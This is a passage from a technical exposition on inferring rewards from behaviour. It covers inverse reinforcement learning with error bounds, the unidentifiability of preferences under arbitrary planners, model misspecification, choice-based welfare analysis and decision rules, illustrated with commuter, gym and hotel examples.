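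A weighted average of occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, so every point in the cone has the form c·(d_E − d), where c ≥ 0 and d is the occupancy measure of some policy. The demonstration therefore implies that π is at least as good as π′ exactly when π and π′ have the same occupancy measure, or when the change in occupancy measure from π to π′ points in the same direction as the change from the demonstrator to some policy.

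The smallest useful example has one state and three actions, a, b and c. A policy's occupancy measure is then the probability of each action. The demonstrator always takes a, so d_E = (1, 0, 0), and the cone consists of all sums of (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) with non-negative weights. So π is at least as good as π′ under every feasible reward if and only if π takes neither b nor c more often than π′ does.

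| π: a, b, c | π′: a, b, c | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | π at least as good |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | π at least as good |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 | Unranked |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, −1 | Unranked |

In the third row, π takes the demonstrator's action more often than π′ does, but the demonstration does not guarantee that π is better. If the reward is 1 for a and c and 0 for b, π has a value of 0.7 and π′ has a value of 0.8. Imitating the demonstrator more closely is a guaranteed improvement only if it does not increase the use of any other action. The same reasoning applies to the house, because its occupancy measures also form a triangle with the demonstrator at one corner. A policy in the house is guaranteed to be at least as good as another if it puts no more weight on either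 of the other two corners.

These rankings come from the linearity of value, much as Chambers and Echenique's come from concavity. P* is defined without either assumption, so it can rank mixtures of actions only if the evaluator knows what the person would choose when offered those mixtures.

With several demonstrations, unanimity over the union of the feasible sets requires d_π − d_π′ to lie in every demonstrator's cone. Unanimity over the intersection requires only that the difference be a sum of points from the various cones, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose the person takes a under one frame and b under another, with a, b and c available each time. Under the intersection, a and b are equally good, and one policy is at least as good as another if it takes c no more often. The union ranks no two different policies. For π to be at least as good as π′, it must take b and c no more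 often under the first frame's rewards, and a and c no more often under the second's. π would then take no action more often than π′, and since the probabilities sum to 1, the two policies would be the same.

The union does not even rank a above c, because the person's choice of b under the second frame does not show how they compare a and c under that frame. In the earlier two-frame example, c came last only because the evaluator knew the full ranking under each frame. To reach the same ranking from demonstrations while respecting the conflict between frames, an observer would also need to see what the person does under each frame when their favourite action is unavailable.

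## Replacing a rationality model with a bound on error

If a demonstrator is not quite optimal, a reward set computed by assuming exact optimality may leave out the true reward. Modelling the demonstrator's noise avoids this only if the model is right. A weaker assumption is that, under the true reward, the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best one by at most ε. This limits the size of the error, and the observer doesn't need to know whether the demonstrator is forgetful, misinformed, biased or in a hurry.

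Chetty (2009), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, makes a similar assumption in economics to study how strongly people's work responds to take-home pay. People may ignore a tax change because adjusting their hours is a nuisance or they haven't noticed it, and modelling every such obstacle would require strong assumptions. Chetty instead allows any deviation from the best choice whose expected cost is below a fixed share of the person's spending. With that share at 1 per cent, fifteen seemingly conflicting estimates are all consistent with a single response, somewhere between a 2.8 and a 5.4 per cent increase in hours or earnings for a 10 per cent rise in take-home pay.

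### From exact optimality to no restriction

In inverse reinforcement learning, the assumption keeps a reward r in the set if

r·d − r·d_E ≤ ε for the occupancy measure d of every policy,

where d_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Each inequality is linear in r. Setting ε to zero gives the feasible set of an optimal demonstrator, and raising ε loosens every inequality by the same amount.

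A linear programme again avoids listing the policies. A reward is in the set if and only if there are numbers v(s) such that

- v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ·E[v(next state)] for every state and action, and
- (1 − γ)·E[v(starting state)] − r·d_E ≤ ε.

The first condition makes v at least as high as the best achievable total, and the second limits how far the demonstrator can be below it.

Like any threshold on the shortfall, ε has no meaning until the observer fixes the scale of the reward. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Every policy is then worth between 0 and 1, so setting ε to 1 rules out none of these reward functions.

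Suppose a commuter can cycle, take the bus or walk, and today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow. The true rewards are 0.5 for cycling, 0.4 for the bus and 0.1 for walking. The commuter has never tried cycling and overestimates the danger, so they always take the bus. The shortfall is therefore 0.1. The second column of the table gives each possible reward equal weight.

| ε | Share of possible rewards in the set | True reward in the set | Largest possible gain from cycling instead |
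|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | No | 0 |
| 0.05 | 37% | No | 0.05 |
| 0.12 | 42% | Yes | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 75% | Yes | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | Yes | 1 |

Suppose a planner could lend the commuter a bicycle at a cost of 0.08 a day, in the same units. With ε at 0.05, the loan is a waste under every reward in the set, although the true gain is 0.1 and the loan is worth making. With ε at 0.12, the loan is worth making under some rewards and not under others, but the planner can still correctly reject a loan that costs 0.15, because it is a waste under every reward in the set. With ε at 0.5, the planner can no longer reject the loan that costs 0.15.

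Nothing in the calculation warns the planner that 0.05 is too low. The set never becomes empty, because it always contains a constant reward.

### Why a small ε removes every ranking

For any positive ε, constant rewards also prevent the unanimity ranking from ordering any two policies with different occupancy measures. The demonstrator's shortfall is zero under a constant reward and changes only slightly when the reward changes slightly, so the set contains every reward close enough to the constant one. Some slight change to the constant reward gives the first policy a higher return than the second, and the opposite change gives the second a higher return.

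When ε is zero, the bus is at least as good as the bicycle under every reward in the set. Raising ε to 0.001 hardly changes the set, but the bicycle might then be better by 0.001, so we can no longer rank the two. We can still put a limit on the possible loss, such as "cycling would gain at most 0.12".

To recover rankings, the observer has to exclude rewards that are nearly constant. Kim and colleagues suggest adding comparisons in which one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a given margin. Suppose the planner has good evidence that the bus is better than walking by at least 0.2, and sets ε to 0.12. Taking the bus every day is then at most 0.12 worse than cycling and at least 0.2 better than walking, so on average it is better than choosing at random between those two by at least (0.2 − 0.12)/2 = 0.04.

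Kim and colleagues also consider requiring a minimum penalty for actions that no demonstrator takes. This requirement is riskier when people overlook good options. With ε at 0.12, any minimum penalty above 0.02 would exclude the commuter's true reward, because the commuter never cycles.

A third option is to assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes. Lazzati and colleagues let the observer specify a range for the shortfall, from L to U. An L above zero rules out constant rewards, but it can split the set of possible rewards in two. Suppose a person faces four equally common situations and takes action a₁ in three of them and a₂ in the fourth. Action a₁ is worth θ in every situation, and a₂ is worth 0. If the shortfall is between 0.1 and 0.2, then θ is either between 0.4 and 0.8 or between about −0.27 and −0.13. The observer cannot tell whether the person is wrong in the one situation where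 they take a₂ or in the three where they take a₁.

### One optimal expert among worse ones

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* used such bounds earlier, but assumed that one expert is optimal. The observer knows an upper limit on how far each of the others falls short. The paper gives the example of a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and beginners.

The optimal expert's behaviour sets no upper limit on the penalties for the actions they avoid, but a worse expert who takes some of those actions provides a limit for the ones they take. In the house example, the optimal demonstrator moves from the hall to the kitchen and stays there. Suppose a second resident always stays in the hall, and the observer knows that this is at most 0.4 worse than acting optimally. The penalty for staying in the hall, A0, must then be between 0 and 0.4. This keeps the reward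 for someone who likes the kitchen (A0 = 0.3) in the set and rules out the reward for someone who dislikes breaking a routine (A0 = 1). The penalty for leaving the kitchen is as uncertain as before, because the second resident is never in the kitchen.

A worse expert is therefore most informative when they behave very differently from the best expert but do almost as well. If the two behave identically, or if the limit on the worse expert's loss is as large as the largest possible loss, the set of possible rewards does not shrink. The extra information also requires more data, and when the worse experts choose actions at random, the number of samples needed can rise steeply as the probabilities of those actions fall.

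### Learning without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has their own error bound, and the observer keeps the rewards that satisfy all the bounds, which is appropriate if the demonstrators share one reward. The linear programme uses the same v for every demonstrator, so each new demonstrator adds only one inequality.

A new demonstrator shrinks the set of rewards if and only if their bound is smaller than their largest shortfall under any reward already in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. If the earlier demonstrators visited N state-action pairs and the new one spends a share α of their time on other pairs, the set shrinks when the new bound is below α/N. This is because the earlier demonstrators are all optimal under the reward that assigns 1/N to each pair they visited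 and 0 to the rest, but the new one falls α/N short, so the new bound excludes that reward. If N is 10 and α is 0.2, a bound below 0.02 is enough.

Kim and colleagues measure how close the set comes to the one an optimal demonstrator would give. Their measure is the largest shortfall of the truly optimal policy under any reward in the set. They prove two upper limits on this shortfall, and both hold if no declared bound is too small.

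The first limit applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The gap is at most the mixture's average bound plus the total difference between its occupancy measure and the optimal one. If a demonstrator with a bound of 0.05 takes the better of two actions 95 per cent of the time, its occupancy measure differs from the optimal one by 0.05 on each action, or 0.1 in total, so the gap is at most 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

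The second limit needs demonstrators with varied weaknesses and nearly exact bounds, but none of them has to be close to optimal. For every misleading reward r̃, under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, the theorem requires a reference reward r′, under which the optimal policy is best, and a demonstrator who meets two conditions. The demonstrator's shortfall under r′ must be within δ of their bound, and moving from r′ to r̃ must increase the optimal policy's value by more than the demonstrator's. If these requirements are met, the gap is at most δ.

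The proof adds up shortfalls. Suppose δ is 0.02 and a demonstrator's bound is 0.1. The demonstrator falls 0.09 short of the optimal policy under r′ and at least 0.09 short of it under r̃. The optimal policy is itself 0.03 below the best under r̃, so the demonstrator's total shortfall there is at least 0.12. This exceeds their bound and excludes r̃. If the observer had cautiously declared a bound of 0.2, r̃ would have stayed in the set.

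If every demonstrator's error bound is positive, neither limit can reach zero, because nearly constant rewards remain in the set and some of them make another policy slightly better than the optimal one. Exact recovery therefore requires either a demonstrator who has a bound of zero and is in fact optimal, or extra constraints such as comparisons.

### Comparison with single-reward estimators

Kim and colleagues also prove that two common estimators can remain far from the truth when the first limit is close to zero. One is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits the noisy-choice model to all the demonstrations together. Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and a is better. One good demonstrator takes a 95 per cent of the time and has a bound of 0.05. Two bad demonstrators always take b and have a bound of 1. The rewards in the set put b ahead of a by at most 0.05/0.95,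 or about 0.05. With the noise parameter set to 1 for everyone, maximum entropy puts b ahead by 0.77 on a scale where the maximum is 1. Treating the bad demonstrators as noisier helps only until there are enough of them to outweigh the good one.

The other estimator fits a reward to rankings of demonstrations. In the example, one demonstrator always takes a, the best of three actions. Two others almost always take b and occasionally take a, and a fourth always takes c. The estimator uses three comparisons, each ranking one of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. It assigns all the reward to b because the higher-ranked demonstrator almost always takes b in two of the three comparisons.

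Both examples depend on how good the declared bounds are. In the second, the observer declares the first demonstrator optimal, while the ranking estimator gets no comparison between that demonstrator and the two who favour b. The examples show that good bounds are valuable, but not that an observer without them should prefer the set.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts to a goal. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals and ignored the others. The table gives the shortfall of the optimal policy under the estimated reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

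| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second half of the table is more impressive because none of those demonstrators is good. But the scores are for one reward chosen from the set rather than the whole set. Kim and colleagues chose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a baseline policy, which they assumed to be much worse. They also gave every demonstrator a bound of 0.1 regardless of their actual shortfall, so the experiment does not show how the results depend on ε.

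A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. The rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 expected from a constant reward. Part of the advantage here may come from the baseline, which the maximum-entropy method did not use. The baseline solutions had "unknown" in place of every tool, which is exactly the error the demonstrators made.

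### How much of a model remains

Kim and colleagues call their approach "model-free", which is true in the sense that the observer doesn't have to describe how mistakes arise. The bound also assumes less than the usual noise model. If a person chooses among n actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × reward), their shortfall is at most log(n)/β, which is 0.11 for three actions and a β of 10. Many people who don't choose this way satisfy the same bound, including the commuter, who makes the same mistake every day.

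But the bound is still an assumption about how reward and behaviour are related, and behaviour alone cannot confirm it. The commuter's record would be the same whether cycling were worse than the bus or far better. Chetty makes the same point about labour supply, where any response to pay fits the data unless we limit how much people lose through their errors. He adds that his bounds are valid only if the underlying model is correct apart from those errors. Similarly, a generous ε does not make up for an important feature missing from the states.

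Behaviour can sometimes show that a bound is too small. For shoppers, economists measure this with Afriat's efficiency index, which *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) describes as by far the most widely used measure of how rational a set of choices is. The inconsistent shopper described earlier spent 9 each week when the other week's basket cost only 6. Whichever basket is better, the shopper could have bought it for 6 in one of the weeks but spent 9 on the other basket, wasting at least a third of that week's budget. The true waste may be larger, and a shopper who makes the same mistake every week can look perfectly efficient.

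A similar one-sided result holds for auctions. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, estimate what advertisers are willing to pay, assuming only that they learn to bid reasonably well. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, the method treats both a bidder's value v for winning and their regret r as unknown. Regret is the extra profit per round that the best fixed bid would have earned.

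Suppose a bidder wins 40 per cent of rounds and pays 0.8 per round on average. A higher bid would have won 60 per cent and cost 1.2, and a lower one would have won 20 per cent and cost 0.2. Comparing profits gives

r ≥ 0.2v − 0.4 and r ≥ 0.6 − 0.2v.

The bids imply a regret of at least 0.1, since no value of v is consistent with less, but they set no maximum. At 0.1, v must be 2.5. At 0.2, it can be anything from 2 to 3, and at 0.5, anything from 0.5 to 4.5.

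This minimum, like the one from Afriat's index, exists only because the model rules out indifference in advance, here by measuring payments in money. If rewards are unrestricted, there is not even a minimum.

### Where a defensible bound could come from

One option is to assume that people err as little as the data allow. In the auction example, this assumption gives a value of 2.5. It has some empirical support. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports that a method that treats lower regret as more likely predicted behaviour better than classical models did in several experiments. But the assumption would fail for the commuter, whose choices are consistent with zero error.

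Another way to set the bound is to ask how large a loss people would tolerate. Chetty calculates that ignoring the US tax reform of 1986 would have cost all but the top earners less than 2 per cent of their income a year, and studies found that only top earners responded in the short run. This supports the idea that people ignore small losses and act on large ones. The method is harder to apply to a reward with no natural unit, because the meaning of "at most 0.1" then depends on how the observer scaled the reward.

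A bound may also come from a proof about how the demonstrator learns. If a learner's total shortfall after T rounds is at most √T, its average shortfall per round is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Bidding software may come with such a guarantee, but for a person it is an assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a guarantee is enough to learn what to do, but not how much reward every action gives. When there is only one state, an observer who always copies the learner's previous action has a total shortfall at most 1 above the learner's bound. But no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the other actions' rewards, no matter how long the observer watches.

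When nobody knows the bound, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose one and tightening it while checking performance on separate data. Those data must include something other than more examples of the same behaviour, such as comparisons between options. If people who have tried both cycling and the bus tell the planner that cycling is better by at least 0.08, no reward is consistent with an ε of 0.05, which shows that this bound is too tight.

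The planner can also work backwards from the decision. Under every reward in the commuter's set, a bicycle loan costing 0.15 isn't worthwhile as long as ε is below 0.15. The planner therefore doesn't need to know the commuter's exact shortfall, only whether it could reach 0.15.

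## What is left when nothing is assumed about rationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn about a person without assuming anything about their rationality, not even a limit on their errors. They describe the person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, meaning any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy π exactly and tries to split it into p and R.

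The policy does not restrict the reward at all, because for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π (their Theorem 1). To prove this, let p be the planner that maps every reward function to π.

A commuter who always catches the bus may like the bus and plan well, hate the bus and reliably pick what they hate, or care only about cycling and take the bus out of habit. Watching them in other cities would not show which is true, because each kind of explanation can be made to fit whatever they do there. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the case of a person known to be optimal, where watching them in enough different environments could remove most of the ambiguity. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

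Without any assumption about the planner, the set of candidate rewards contains every reward function, so unanimity cannot be used to rank any two policies with different occupancy measures. If the measures are d and d′, let r = d − d′. Then r·(d − d′) is a positive sum of squares, so the first policy is better under r and the second is better under −r. A small positive error bound also left every pair unranked, but it capped what the commuter could gain by switching to the bicycle, and that cap no longer holds when nothing is assumed about the planner.

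### At least half of the worst possible loss

The regret of a policy under a reward function is its shortfall from the best policy under that function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive false reward readings. In one example, a household robot gets the highest possible reading in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. If the robot bakes cakes instead, the reading for cakes might be the false one. When any kind of corruption is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The same bound applies to an observer who knows nothing about a person's planner.

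The proof pairs each reward R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest values any policy can reach under R, and let V be the value of the machine's policy under R. The machine's regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the best achievable value is −m and the machine gets −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the machine does, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is also the largest regret possible under R, choosing the R that maximizes it shows that the machine's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible under any reward.

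Choosing at random can at best halve the largest possible regret, and it does so only when there are two options. Suppose a planner books a commuter's transport, each option is worth between −1 and 1 a day, and today's choice does not affect tomorrow's. The largest possible regret is 2. A planner who always books the same option may incur this full regret, since that option may be worth −1 and another 1. Choosing each option with equal probability minimises the worst-case regret, which is then 1 with two options, 4/3 with three and 1.98 with a hundred.

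Cautious decision rules therefore can't make use of what the commuter does. A planner who compares policies by their lowest possible value finds them all tied at −1, because one of the candidate rewards gives −1 to everything. A planner who compares them by their largest possible regret chooses at random. Copying the commuter is no safer, because it has a regret of 2 if they reliably pick what they hate.

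The proof fails if the planner can exclude one reward from each mirrored pair, R and −R. An error bound can make this possible, because a policy that is close to the best under R is close to the worst under −R.

### Why simplicity does not help

Preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do, does little to rule out implausible planners, such as one that ignores its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R gives π, so a pair that explains the behaviour cannot be much simpler than π. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns π. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, much like the "dislikes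 breaking a routine" reward in the house example.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible planner-reward pair (p, R) from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and the program for the new pair needs only two extra minus signs. For example, saying that someone hates the bus and plans backwards is about as simple as saying that they like it and plan well.

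These results depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that sensible pairs are much more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair would have to specify, for instance, why an arbitrary number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The argument about negated pairs doesn't depend on that claim, only on using a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

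### A behaviour model that is slightly wrong

The observer must therefore assume something about the planner, and the assumption will be at least partly false. Skalse (2025) points out in a doctoral thesis that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each standard model tolerates when the observer has unlimited data.

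| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policy correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | None | None |
| Better actions have exponentially higher probability | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level only |
| The person gains some reward from randomness | More than under strict optimality, fewer than in the row above | A wrong weight on randomness only |

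The middle row is encouraging if the observer only wants the best policy. Suppose a commuter cycles on 50 per cent of days, walks on 30 per cent and takes the bus on 20 per cent. If cycling really is best for them, the observer identifies the best policy, whatever produced the other numbers. But if the commuter walks mainly out of habit and the bus would be better for them than walking, the observer wrongly ranks walking above the bus, which matters when the bicycle breaks. And if the commuter mostly walks because they overestimate the danger of cycling, the observer gets even the best policy wrong.

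Economists who apply revealed preference to AI also assume a choice rule. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) asks whether an AI agent that chooses for a person follows that person's preferences or different ones. He proves that, outside exceptional cases, the agent's choices alone identify how similar the two sets of preferences are. He assumes that the choices are a mixture of two Luce rules, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to a fixed weight.

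In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1. For example, suppose someone chooses between two options and the noise parameter is 1. They choose the first option 50.25 per cent of the time if the rewards are 0.01 and 0, and 49.75 per cent of the time if the rewards are 0 and 0.01. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred ranking.

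This result sounds worse than it is, because the distance ignores scale and so counts reversing a trivial preference the same as reversing a strong one. But the observer cannot be sure that the preference is trivial, since behaviour does not separate the strength of a preference from the noise.

Errors in the discount factor are more troubling. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct factor does not guarantee nearly correct policies, though in 2022 they had expected it to produce them. However small the error, the inferred reward may be 0.5 or more away from the true one in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

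Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. A reward of 900 for drinking coffee, followed by −1,000 the next day, is then worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. The observer can add this pair to any candidate reward function without changing how well it fits. If the person's discount factor is actually 0.89, the pair is worth 10, which may outweigh everything else in the reward function.

Slightly wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the permitted rewards might help, since the proof relies on packages like this one, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. Computing the whole set of rewards that fit does not solve the problem on its own, because a wrong model or too small an error bound can exclude the true reward from the set.

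### People whose discounting is inconsistent

Many psychologists and economists think that no fixed discount factor describes people well. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t periods away has weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership and k = 1. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising one period later, 30 for the benefits one period after that, and 0 for going home. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

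Such a person's behaviour depends on how they plan. A resolute person sticks to the first judgement, buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never buy it. With a fixed discount factor, all three would behave identically.

Suppose the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts and plans, and a machine uses the inferred reward to find the best policy under a fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where each episode ends within a limited number of steps, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies for the machine. The only exception is when the person's weight on the next period equals the machine's discount factor. Even then, the same problem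 arises in some environments if the weights differ at a later period that an episode can reach.

In the gym example, we can build such a rival by hand by adding 20 to the reward for buying and subtracting 40 from the reward for whatever the person does next.

| | Original | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 19 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
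| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic value of the whole plan at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic gain from exercising once the person has bought | −1 | −1 |
| Value of the whole plan with a factor of 0.9 | 8.9 | −7.1 |

A naive person behaves the same way under both rewards, and so does a sophisticated one. But with a factor of 0.9, the machine should get the person to the gym under the original reward and keep them from buying a membership under the rival. A method that returns a single reward would pick one of these answers. Requiring unanimity over the whole set leaves the two unranked, which is correct given what the observer knows.

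The difficulty arises because the person and the machine discount differently, so it also occurs when they use two different fixed factors. A hyperbolic discounter cannot avoid it, because no fixed factor matches their weights over every horizon. Choosing a fixed factor is also a value judgement. Skalse and Abate note that when a person's preferences change over time, it is no longer clear what makes one policy better than another. They leave open what happens when the observer is also wrong about the form of the discounting.

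### Does choice-based welfare analysis escape?

Bernheim and Rangel do not split behaviour into a planner and a reward, so Theorem 1 does not apply to their method. If the commuter never cycles when a bus is available, P* ranks the bus above the bicycle, even though a bus-hater who plans backwards would make the same choices.

Bernheim and Rangel can rank the two because they adopt the norm that an evaluator should never overrule a choice in the welfare-relevant domain. The commuter's record neither supports nor refutes this norm. For someone whose choices are perfectly consistent, it gives the same ranking as assuming perfect rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann's gap between what people do and what is good for them remains, and Bernheim and Rangel bridge it with a value judgement instead of a psychological one. They must also judge which features are frames and which situations belong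 in the domain.

The norm is hardest to accept when a person makes the same mistake in every frame. Suppose the commuter overestimates the danger of cycling both morning and evening, whatever the default or the posters. P* then ranks the bus above the bicycle, reproducing the mistake. If the commuter made the mistake only in the morning, their choices would conflict and P* would leave the two options unranked, which would alert the evaluator to the conflict. A ranking under P* is therefore no evidence that the person understood the options.

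Removing mistaken choices helps only if the person chooses differently elsewhere. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. An evaluator can ignore those choices and look at what the same people do when they notice the traffic, but has no contrasting choices to look at for the commuter.

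When most or all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or early childhood, Bernheim and Rangel accept some paternalism. The evaluator replaces the suspect choices with proxies, such as the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. For the commuter, these might be the choices of neighbours who know the accident figures. But the neighbours may enjoy cycling more than the commuter does, and the commuter's own choices cannot rule that out.

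Proxies can also bring back the behaviour model that the method was supposed to avoid. For someone who has paralysing anxiety attacks, Bernheim and Rangel would model how feelings affect choices in people who decide well, then use the model to predict what such a person would choose during an attack. They would not simply substitute the choices of a calm person, because that person's feelings are different.

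### Options that a person never notices

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, show that P* can even rank two options opposite to the person's preference. In their model, a person has one stable ranking but considers only some of the available options and picks the best of those. The only restriction on attention is that removing an option the person ignores does not change what they consider.

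For example, a booking site lists hotels in the order A, B, C, D, but hides B whenever A is available because the two have the same owner. A traveller reads only the first two listings. The traveller likes D best, then B, then C, then A.

| Hotels available | Listings the traveller reads | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A |
| A, B, C | A, C | C |
| A, B, D | A, D | D |
| A, B, C, D | A, C | C |
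| B, C, D | B, C | B |
| B, D | B, D | D |
| A, C, D | A, C | C |
| C, D | C, D | D |

The traveller never chooses B when A is available, so A P* B, although they prefer B to A.

Masatlioglu and colleagues can recover the true order from the choices alone. The traveller chooses B from B, C and D, but switches to D when C disappears. Removing an ignored option would have changed nothing, so the traveller must have considered C and preferred B to it. The traveller also chooses C from A, C and D, but switches to D when A disappears, so by the same reasoning they prefer C to A. The order is therefore B over C over A.

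This inference depends on the restriction on attention. Without any such restriction, as Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge, any preference fits any choices, because the person may have ignored everything except what they chose. This is the same result as Theorem 1, with attention in place of the planner.

Choices may also fail to show whether limited attention is the right explanation. Patel proves that whenever a standard model of fully attentive people with different tastes explains who buys a good, the model of shoppers who have the same tastes but ignore expensive goods explains it equally well.

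Defenders of P* can reply that the traveller misperceived the options, which is a reason to remove a situation from the domain. If the site's records show that it hid B, the evaluator can drop the choice of A from A and B. The reply is sound, but the site hid B in every situation that included A, so the evaluator has to remove them all. That leaves no situation in which the traveller could choose between the two, and P* then ranks each above the other, because neither is ever chosen when the other is available. The evaluator therefore has to observe or predict a new choice, made on a page that shows both hotels. If the traveller picks B there, P* correctly ranks B above A.

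The two methods therefore reach the same answer from different evidence. Masatlioglu and colleagues need a correct theory of attention, while Bernheim and Rangel need to find out what the traveller saw and then observe or predict another choice.

### What has to come from outside the data

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. They hope that a few simple ones would be enough for a machine to infer the rest. Some of the evidence they cite suggests that people may share few of these assumptions. In one study, Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and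 some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the outside assumption concerns the planner. It may be a full behaviour model or only a bound on error. The observer must also specify the discounting, the transitions and the range of permitted rewards. Data can sometimes show that an assumption about the planner is wrong, because some models, such as Masatlioglu and colleagues', rule out certain patterns of choice. But a model that passes every such test may still imply the wrong reward, as the negated planner shows.

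Choice-based welfare analysis needs a norm, a distinction between options and frames, and evidence about what people perceived. No pattern of choices could refute the norm. The other judgements are easier to examine, because a critic can put an excluded choice situation back into the analysis and see which rankings disappear. Bernheim and Rangel would settle serious disagreements with evidence about how the person processed information, which is a much narrower question than what the person truly wants.

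No record of bus rides shows whether the commuter who fears cycling would still take the bus if they knew the accident figures, so both approaches lack this information.

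## Choosing a policy when only a set of rewards is known

A partial ranking does not always determine which policy to choose. Suppose the commuter can have only a permanent bus pass or a permanent bicycle hire. The bus pass is better under some feasible rewards and the bicycle hire is better under others, but the machine still has to book one. It needs a decision rule, which turns a set of rewards into a policy.

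### Four decision rules

- The default rule keeps a given default policy unless another policy is at least as good under every reward in the set and better under at least one.
- The maximin rule chooses the policy whose worst value over the set is highest.
- The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest shortfall from the best policy, over the set, is smallest.
- The averaging rule gives each reward a weight and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average value.

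These rules can disagree even in a tiny problem. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an expert can take a top or bottom route and takes the top one. The top route earns 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. The observer assumes the expert falls short of the best policy by at most ε = 25. The expert's shortfall is 0 under the first reward and 20 under the second, so both rewards stay in the set, along with every weighted average of the two.

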